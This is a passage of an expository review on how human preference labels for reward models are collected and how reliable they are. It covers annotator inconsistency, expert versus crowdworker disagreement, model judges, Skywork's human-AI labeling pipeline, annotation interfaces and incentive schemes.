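In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, or 59% for choices they had first marked as slight preferences. If each label independently has a 0.2 probability of flipping from the person's underlying preference, two labels from the same person match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes and the same flip rate would match no more often. The sample is small, but the results suggest that unstable choices, rather than differences in taste, can account for a good deal of ordinary disagreement.

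*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses annotators' inconsistency in their own ratings to challenge the view that disagreement reflects taste. It argues that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

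The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to the lack of any real preference, 32% to a preference formed on the spot, 9% to problems such as careless reading, and one case to a genuine but unsettled view. These percentages describe only cases selected for inconsistency, and the researchers assigned the categories by looking at the content. A 15-point change in a rating also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice between two answers. Still, the finding complicates the taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences*, because annotators who split over a pair of answers may seem to have different tastes when some of them had no settled preference.

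Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, inattention, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. A mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Its 300 participants had to move the cursor over blurred text to read it, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. Annotators who disagreed had covered about as many of the words as those who agreed (57% against 58%) and had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). They also went back and forth between the two answers more often. This suggests hesitation over a close call more than carelessness, though the interface may have made people read more attentively than usual.

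### What high agreement can hide

Participants in the same experiment often skipped the ends of answers, especially the ones they rejected. If a serious error comes in the last paragraph, three annotators may all miss it and agree. Annotators may also agree because they make other errors in common or follow the same simple cue. If they all pick the longer answer, they agree perfectly, but a program that counts words could produce the same labels.

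Agreement can also be high because the answers annotators compare are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values they wanted a chatbot's answers to express varied much more than the values in language models' answers. When the researchers drew four answers to a prompt from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%. Someone who wants religious comfort after a bereavement cannot express that preference if both answers are secular, and their label may look like agreement with the other annotators.

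### Majority labels and individual labels

The case for majority labels is strongest in the extension role, where annotators stand in for the designers. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one labeler. If the researchers' choices were always right and labelers' errors were independent, the majority would match them 81% of the time. Shared errors or inconsistency among the researchers may explain the shortfall.

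Majority labels also give the reward model a more consistent target. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models irrelevant cues such as formatting. In *Diverging Preferences*, a standard reward model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices slightly better than one trained on all the labels (66.3% vs. 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% vs. 67.8% on HelpSteer2). Somebody eventually has to settle the disagreement, because a chatbot usually has to give one answer.

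Individual labels preserve information that a developer may need later and cannot recover from a majority vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore urges dataset builders to publish each annotator's label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per item do so. Some later reward models, including those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), learn from the share of votes for each answer.

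Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that choosing a single best answer can discard others that most people would accept. For example, people might accept either 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when the wider federation was formed, as the year Malaysia became independent. Each of the study's 107 prompts had three answers, which were judged by three of the 20 Malaysian participants. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority.

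That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that second-best answers are often acceptable, but the evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons.

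A more direct test is to train some models on every rating and others on the majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used DPO to train seven models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. However, the full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, so the models trained on it also had more data. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents dissenting views more fairly.

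Like Röttger and colleagues, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates tasks that draw on personal beliefs, where disagreement is worth keeping, from tasks where disagreement is a mistake to fix. Telling mistakes from differences of belief may require several people to label each item, and the same people to label it more than once. Filtering out unreliable annotators can also shift the results. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators may still be wrong, since a person can apply a mistaken standard consistently.

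Repeated labels cannot show which side of a disagreement is correct. If four annotators split three to one over the two ibuprofen answers, the dissenter may have misread an answer or be the only one who knows about the effect on blood pressure. To find out, a developer has to check the labels against outside evidence, such as a medical reference. But no reference work can settle a disagreement over how much weight to give clarity relative to accuracy.

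## What changes when experts replace crowdworkers

If the one annotator who knows about ibuprofen and blood pressure is a pharmacist, a developer might reasonably hire pharmacists for every medical comparison. Pharmacists cost more than crowdworkers, whom developers recruit through online platforms for short tasks, but the benefit of hiring them is less obvious. An expert may know a fact that a search would also find, so a model could do the same work. The expert may instead have experience that no source records, or a different idea of what a good answer is.

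### Two pools on the same pairs

MultiPref allows a direct comparison between crowdworkers and experts. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as holding a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group did not vary. Jha checked this assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

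This makes it hard to say what "the expert label" is. Two annotators who split have no majority, so the researcher needs a rule. Suppose one expert picks answer A, the other picks B, and both crowdworkers pick B. Under a rule that resolves splits in favor of A, the experts and the crowd name opposite winners. Under a rule that calls every split a tie, they don't. Jha tried several rules, and the results varied widely:

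| Treatment of split pools | Majority label differs | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and use only pairs where each pool was unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

Jha's main result therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The two pools named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one pool chose a tie and the other a winner. Jha regards 9.2% as a floor, because unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge. The 2.5% in the table counts the same 265 or so reversals, but as a share of 10,461 pairs instead of 2,885, because when every split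 counts as a tie, a reversal requires both pools to be unanimous.

MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human votes on the answers, gave similar figures when its authors were compared with experts they had recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups disagreed on 30.5%, including 8.5% where they chose opposite winners. Crowdworkers' ignorance cannot explain this gap, since no crowdworkers took part. The experts departed from the authors' judgments even though the authors were in the position of designers, whose judgments hired annotators are supposed to apply to more cases.

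A reversal rate of 9% does not establish that the pools have different standards, however. Suppose all four annotators came from a single pool, nobody used ties, and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time. If the first two agreed with each other and the last two did too, the chance that they named opposite winners would be:

2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 0.088

Careless mistakes alone could thus produce nearly the same rate, without any difference in expertise. A better baseline would compare two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and count how often they prefer opposite responses. MultiPref has the individual labels needed for this, but Jha does not report the comparison.

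### Why the ranking of models did not change

Jha also ranked the six MultiPref models by win rate, and expert and crowd labels produced the same order. In MT-Bench, which covers a different set of six models, the authors' labels and the recruited experts' labels also produced identical rankings. Many reversals cancel out in a ranking because some help a model and others hurt it. In MultiPref, replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

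Two neighboring models swap ranks only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. One gap in the MultiPref ranking was 11.1 points, far too large for those two models to swap. The smallest gap was 0.8 points, and those two models had a 38% chance of swapping.

Adding models to a ranking narrows the gaps between neighbors and creates more pairs that could swap. Jha estimated the chance of at least one swap for different numbers of models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. With six models, the gaps are 4.0 points and the estimated chance is 0.28. With ten, the gaps are only 2.2 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each pair of neighbors then has about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is about 1 − 0.80⁹ = 0.87,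 close to Jha's estimate of 0.86. For twenty models, the estimate is 0.9997.

These numbers are rough. When Jha resampled the real MultiPref pairs, the two rankings differed in 28% of the samples. Jha takes the match with the 0.28 above as support for extrapolating to larger rankings. But a whole ranking must be at least as likely to change as any one pair within it, and Jha's estimate for the closest pair is 38%, so the two methods must be measuring somewhat different things. The general point does not depend on these numbers, since a smaller change in the labels can alter a crowded ranking.

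Jha conjectures that the choice between experts and crowdworkers matters more for training than for rankings, because a reward model learns from individual pairs. The paper does not test this by training one. Scattered disagreements between the two groups would largely cancel out in a reward model too, so the choice would matter most if the groups disagreed in a consistent direction, for example if crowdworkers favored answers that sound confident.

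### Errors that crowdworkers miss

Finding out whether experts judge more accurately than crowdworkers requires a standard of correctness from outside both groups. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts much, and that the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

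*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's confidence affects the errors people report. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially when the wording was assertive. When the wording was cautious, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in the models' ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer.

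More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues cite a similar problem in code, where people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of expertise. The researchers weren't specialists in the topics of the answers, which included news summaries and how-to guides. They took more care than the crowdworkers, who might have found the same mistakes if they had checked every claim.

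### Medical knowledge and medical judgment

A medical study comes closer to separating what annotators know from how carefully they work. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers looked for errors in each section. The students and AI researchers, but not the professionals, had to consult at least one source. GPT-5 checked the same sections. General practitioners and professional fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first annotators had disagreed with each other or one of them had disagreed with GPT-5.

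A single first-round annotator caught 21% of the sections that the practitioners judged faulty, and GPT-5 caught 71%. For the sections that the fact-checkers judged faulty, the figures were 20% and 80%. The medical professionals in the first round caught fewer errors than the students and AI researchers. Their training apparently did not make up for reading without a source at hand, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

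GPT-5's figures are somewhat inflated because its own flags helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. In new runs whose flags were not used to select sections, it still caught 67% and 74%. Annotators with medical credentials often missed errors that a model noticed, so much of the work of finding factual errors looks like labor rather than judgment.

Specialists can miss errors in other datasets as well. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on answers from MedExpert, a dataset that specialists had labeled, and sent cases where the two disagreed to medical reviewers. When GPT-5 had flagged a section that the specialists had passed, the reviewers agreed that it contained an error 78% of the time. Part of the gap comes from a broader definition of error, which included harmless mistakes that may have been outside the original project's scope.

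Deciding whether a suspicious passage is wrong was harder to do by search alone. Practitioners and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the sections they both reviewed. In 17.9% of these sections, practitioners saw an error where fact-checkers saw none, and in 9.1% the reverse happened. Practitioners may have drawn on clinical experience that isn't in published sources, as Cecil and Freedman suggest, or they may have put more trust in the comments left by the first annotators and GPT-5. Practitioners also disagreed with each other on 19% of the sections that two of them reviewed, so only part of the gap can reflect knowledge that practitioners share.

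Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because nothing in the answer looks wrong. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether model judges could pick out medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. The judges' AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. Between 50% and 81% of the false alarms concerned gaps that the clinicians thought unimportant. Deciding which omissions would put a patient at risk takes more than a list of everything known about a drug, and those judges could not yet do it to the clinicians' standard.

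Laypeople may want something different from an answer than experts do. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which ten laypeople gave all the chatbots similar, favorable ratings. The ChatGPT answers that five physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. This is the same conflict between accuracy and clarity as in the ibuprofen example, and physicians' ratings alone cannot settle it.

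Experts can also be more lenient than non-experts. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated a set of answers by people and ChatGPT 4.32 out of 5 on average, while clinicians outside the specialty rated them 3.95. Specialists may recognize that an answer is correct when other clinicians are cautious about it. Without an independent check of the answers, it is equally possible that the specialists were too generous.

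### Experts with different standards

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences, but their reliability was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. Answers about suicide produced some of the widest disagreement.

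The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A second was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

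Here expertise added judgment, and adding more psychiatrists would only give a better estimate of how the profession is divided. A company could settle this question by writing a rule about reminders, and a model could then check whether answers follow it. The psychiatrists would have helped by showing that the rule was missing. Their training gives them evidence about how a reminder affects patients, but it doesn't by itself entitle them to decide how much risk the public should accept.

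Experts agree closely on some tasks. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who scored legal reasoning against a list of the issues in each case reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), specialists sorted 20 texts according to fixed instructions. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that models labeled consistently, and 60% of the time on texts that models labeled inconsistently. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few texts, but they suggest that sending experts only the cases on which several models disagree could save expert time. This would not catch errors that all the models share.

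### Whether model judges resemble experts or the crowd

A developer who replaces annotators with a model judge also needs to know which annotators the judge resembles. Jha had three open-weight models compare pairs of MultiPref answers in both orders and kept the pairs on which each judge's verdict stayed the same. All three judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9% of the time.

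The cause is unknown. Jha first thought that random noise was hiding part of the effect. If so, more consistent judges should have leaned further toward the crowd, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may instead have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha could not check this without information about their training data. The lean is small next to other influences on the judges. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts, and one judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of pairs after its output format changed.

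Researchers who asked about specific qualities of an answer found the opposite pattern. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and models rated the same 200 supportive conversations on 21 scales. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 scales.

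Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies to people in distress and looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. A majority of lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Agreement with the trained raters' average endorsement scores was higher for two model judges (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than for the lay raters (0.41). The trained raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other, so their scores were not a very reliable standard.

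The same lay raters found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed more. A reward model trained on such raters' preference labels would learn little about endorsement, even if the developer cared about it.

Written definitions may explain why Chi's and Kumar's judges agreed with the experts while Jha's agreed with the crowd. Chi's and Kumar's judges looked for behaviors that experts had defined, whereas Jha's gave an overall preference and could rely on whatever preferences they had learned. Crowdworkers in Kumar's study answered the same questions as the experts but did not match them, so definitions were not enough for people with little training. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving the same judge the same answers with and without the experts' definitions.

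Results in law are similarly mixed. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, ran the alternative annotator test on 50 answers with three legal experts. A group of model judges replaced each expert in turn and came closer than that expert to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the answers, which was enough to pass. But in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers rated one model's answers clearly better than another's, while a model judge's ratings showed no significant difference. The size of the judge also matters. Using the same lists of legal issues as the two lawyers above, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached an alpha of 0.53 and a 4-billion-parameter version only 0.20. If a larger model can apply the list as well as a lawyer, applying it has become labor, even though it draws on legal knowledge.

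Laypeople's judgments are sometimes more useful than experts'. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that most models judged contracts more like laypeople than like legal professionals. Courts often ask what an ordinary reasonable person would understand, and a model that judged like a lawyer would be less useful for checking that. In Kumar and colleagues' study, people who had asked for support rated the replies they received on six scales, and crowdworkers matched these ratings better than experts did (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). The crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have agreed more only because both rated generously. But if the goal is for people to feel understood, the experts' training isn't enough to justify relying on their scores.

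The depth of expertise might matter as well. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had researchers compare AI-written scientific reports on questions near their own field and on questions they wrote themselves about topics they knew intimately. The model judge's scores matched their preferences on 65.0% of comparisons for questions near their field and 57.3% for questions on their own topics. The two sets of questions differed, and with only 60 and 75 comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. A follow-up is more suggestive. When the researchers saw the judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether a passage was relevant, they adopted its answer more often on questions near their field, while on their own topics they tended to call the difference subjective.

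### The missing training experiment

These studies compare labels with each other or compare a judge with labels. None of them trains two otherwise identical models, one on expert labels and the other on crowd labels, so they cannot show whether the differences persist in a trained model.

The experiment would be easy to begin, because *ResponseRank* already describes most of the procedure. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref by drawing one of the four labels for each pair at random, which mixed experts with crowdworkers. A new experiment could draw only from experts in one set of runs and only from crowdworkers in another, keeping the pairs and the starting model the same. Several runs of each kind would show how much reward models differ by chance. The test would need pairs with independently checked answers, because scoring the models against the majority of all four labels,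 as *ResponseRank* did, would not show which pool was right.

In the next stage, the developer would train language models with these reward models. Specialists would check the language models' answers for errors and dangerous omissions, while laypeople would report whether they understood them. The developer could also train other models on labels from crowdworkers who had the relevant reference works in front of them, or on AI labels made with the same references. If those models performed as well as the ones trained on expert labels, the experts would have been supplying knowledge that a search could replace. If they performed worse, the developer would still have to find out whether the experts knew something the references left out or applied a different standard.

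## Experiments on annotators' effort, information and tools

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight reward models, researchers at Skywork AI gave the same annotators different amounts of information and help, including reference works, and measured the quality of the reward model trained on each set of labels. Other researchers have rearranged the answers on the screen, shown annotators an AI's suggested label, or offered bonuses for accuracy. Experiments like these can separate the effect of working conditions from the effect of who the annotators are.

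### How Skywork combined human and AI labels

The Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets whose labels varied in quality. People could not check every pair, so the team used human labels on a small part of the data and had models extend those labels to the rest.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities a user would want, along with a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators corrected these notes and decided which answer was better. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but could not leave the decision to a model. The team called the resulting labels "gold" and labels from models "silver".

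Each round then had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model had trouble with. A gold pair that it got wrong brought in up to eight similar pairs. A pair that it got right with probability p brought in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
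3. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each model and then combined the results across models.

A single human decision could therefore expose a weakness in the reward model and also serve as a precedent for many AI labels.

The second stage involved no annotators. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept it. Otherwise the language models judged the pair again, guided by gold examples. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it as a filter. A pair passed if its original label matched this model's preference and that of either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labeling.

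After filtering, 26 million pairs remained. Reversing labels from the discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the rejected labels were backward. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set alone.

### What information and tools added

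The Skywork team tested the human part of this process in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks and added pairs that annotators had checked under three conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no added pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
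| The same, plus the notes and guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first condition, the closest to ordinary preference labeling, barely helped. About two-thirds of the total gain came with the last step, when annotators could look things up and run code.

The smaller differences are uncertain because the team used a different subset of the data for each condition, to keep annotators from remembering pairs. Reward models the team had trained on the three subsets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore come from differences between the subsets, and the further 0.7 from the notes and guidelines is only slightly larger than that margin. The 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain this way.

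A second ablation compared human and AI checking. Letting language models filter the new pairs without human examples improved the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the language models' prompts improved AI checking by 0.9 points. If the human condition followed the full protocol, nearly the same treatment gained 2.3 points in this ablation and 3.2 in the other, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Both ablations covered only the first of the eight rounds, because each round depends on the one before and the team considered it infeasible to repeat the whole process for every condition.

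In the best "human" condition, the annotator was responsible for the verdict, but tools did much of the checking. A search engine found the facts, a model ran the code, and an AI assistant might have explained the answer. The difference between 2.3 points for people and 0.1 for models therefore can't be credited to people alone. No condition gave a model the same guidelines and tools without a person in charge. If such a model had also gained about 3 points, the annotators' contribution would have been labor. A smaller gain would have suggested that people added something, such as knowing which claims to check or when to distrust a tool.

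The Skywork researchers suggest that weak model judges may explain the poor result for AI-only checking, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. Their ablations also test only the reward model, so they do not show how a language model trained on each set of labels would behave. Still, the 0.9-point gain from human examples came from reusing decisions that people had already made. This suggests that annotators could decide a limited number of cases and models could apply those decisions to others, at least where the new cases resemble the old ones.

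### Breaking answers into claims

Annotators may also do better if the answers are easier to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface in which GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims. The interface lists the claims from the two answers side by side, fades those that a model scores as less relevant to the question, and links claims on the same topic. In the ibuprofen example, answer B's long paragraph would become separate statements about raised blood pressure, weakened drugs and asking a pharmacist. Annotators can still read the original text.

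Each of 160 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, made five comparisons with an ordinary layout and five with the DxHF interface. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary layout and 66.3% with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who were not always fully certain, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with DxHF. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF, though some of the extra time may have gone into learning the interface.

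"Accuracy" here means choosing the same answer as the label in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with those crowdworkers only 63% of the time. Participants who matched the labels more often may have made fewer slips or moved closer to the original crowdworkers' tastes. The test also used only ten pairs of answers and excluded questions that required professional knowledge.

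The interface can influence the annotator's choice. Deciding that a claim matters less is part of weighing an answer, and in DxHF a model makes that decision before the annotator starts reading. If DxHF faded the advice to ask a pharmacist because the user had asked only about ibuprofen, an annotator might give that advice too little weight. Shi and colleagues report that participants' choices moved toward the consensus, which could be because they read more carefully or because they all focused on the same claims.

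A follow-up with 36 people tested how much each feature helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface (72 of 108 comparisons), 65.7% without the links (71 of 108) and 63.0% without the fading (68 of 108). With so few comparisons, these differences cannot establish which feature helped. One participant in the main study warned that claims can be misleading when read without the whole text. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence.

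### Reviewing an AI's suggestion

A developer can also show annotators a model's label and ask them to correct it, instead of helping them compare answers. This seems likely to save time, since reviewing a decision should take less work than making one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the idea with 410 annotators. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York with any of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some annotators worked alone. Others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 as text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted options on the form.

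GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. Annotators without help took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Annotators who saw suggestions did report understanding the task better and feeling more confident.

Their labels also changed. The researchers gave an excerpt a tag if at least three of five annotators chose it. Only 40% of GPT-4's tags met this threshold when annotators saw no suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when they did. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Annotators who have read the same suggestion are no longer independent, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the labels became more reliable.

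The shift also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its tags that were correct with the share of the correct tags it found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Anyone who used the second set to decide whether GPT-4 could replace annotators would partly be comparing GPT-4 with itself. Conclusions about the conversations also changed. Unassisted annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a motive in four excerpts, while assisted annotators found it in 19.

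The experiment shows that suggestions change people's labels a lot, but not whether the changes make the labels more accurate, because there was no independent answer key. GPT-4 may have been right about some themes that people missed at first. The annotators were also not specialists, and their task was tagging rather than comparing answers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with known answers, checking figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted the mistakes. After three opening tables, everyone checked seven more, four of which had a wrong figure. Someone who accepted every figure in those seven would have been right 43% of the time, while participants were right about two-thirds of the time.

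How often participants caught a mistake depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A person reviewing a model's work may therefore not notice when it misapplies a written rule.

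The researchers also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more mistakes through but their overall accuracy did not fall. Participants who had expressed more skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked AI. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Reviewers' trust in AI therefore affected their labels even on a task with objective answers.

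### Help with the evidence or with the verdict

The Skywork tools mostly gave annotators evidence, such as search results or program output, and left them to decide what followed from it. In Schroeder's experiment, annotators saw a suggested verdict and decided whether they objected. This difference may explain why help improved the labels in the first case and pulled them toward the model's verdicts in the second. Annotators who no longer have to look up how ibuprofen affects blood pressure can think about how to weigh clarity against accuracy, but if they learn that a model prefers answer B, they can skip both the research and the weighing.

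The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two projects differed in task, annotators and measure of success. Evidence is also hard to separate from a verdict. A model drafted Skywork's notes, which listed the qualities to look for in each answer. A note that a good answer "is easy to follow" would already favor answer A to some extent. Skywork's annotators could edit the notes, but Schroeder's annotators could also reject the suggested tags, and mostly did not. Skywork's benchmark scores don't measure how much the notes influenced annotators.

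The evidence that assistance frees attention for judgment is also indirect. Annotators took longer with DxHF and with suggested tags, so the help did not save them time. DxHF's larger gain among uncertain people could mean that they used the help to think through difficult cases, but it could equally mean that uncertain people are easier to steer.

A better test would randomly assign annotators to see relevant facts, a suggested label, both or neither. Experts would first check the facts for each preference pair and plant some wrong suggestions. Annotators could record a first choice before seeing any help. Facts would be supporting judgment if they mainly corrected choices based on factual mistakes, while suggestions would be replacing it if they changed choices just as often when they were wrong. Schroeder and colleagues propose the milder remedy of showing annotators the model's confidence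 or several alternatives instead of a single set of labels.

Developers influence verdicts even when annotators have no AI assistance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question shifted people's stated preferences toward whichever theory of preference the researchers had chosen. In one such theory, people judge a stretch of behavior by the reward it collects, and in another, by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. The rewording also brought the reward functions learned from the answers closer to what the researchers intended.

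### Pay and attention checks

Tools will not help if annotators click through without reading, so developers also try to measure effort and pay for it. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, since the average participant could expect to earn only 7.5 pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task. Participants may also have been trying already. Their trouble with the rules suggests that many did not understand them, which a bonus alone cannot fix.

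Paying for effort requires a way to measure it, which is hard when annotators can legitimately disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyze a contract that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a check. The check uses golden questions, which are comparisons with a known better answer. In one version of their model, an annotator pays attention to a share θ of the pairs and answers the rest at random:

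probability of choosing the better answer = θp + (1 − θ)/2

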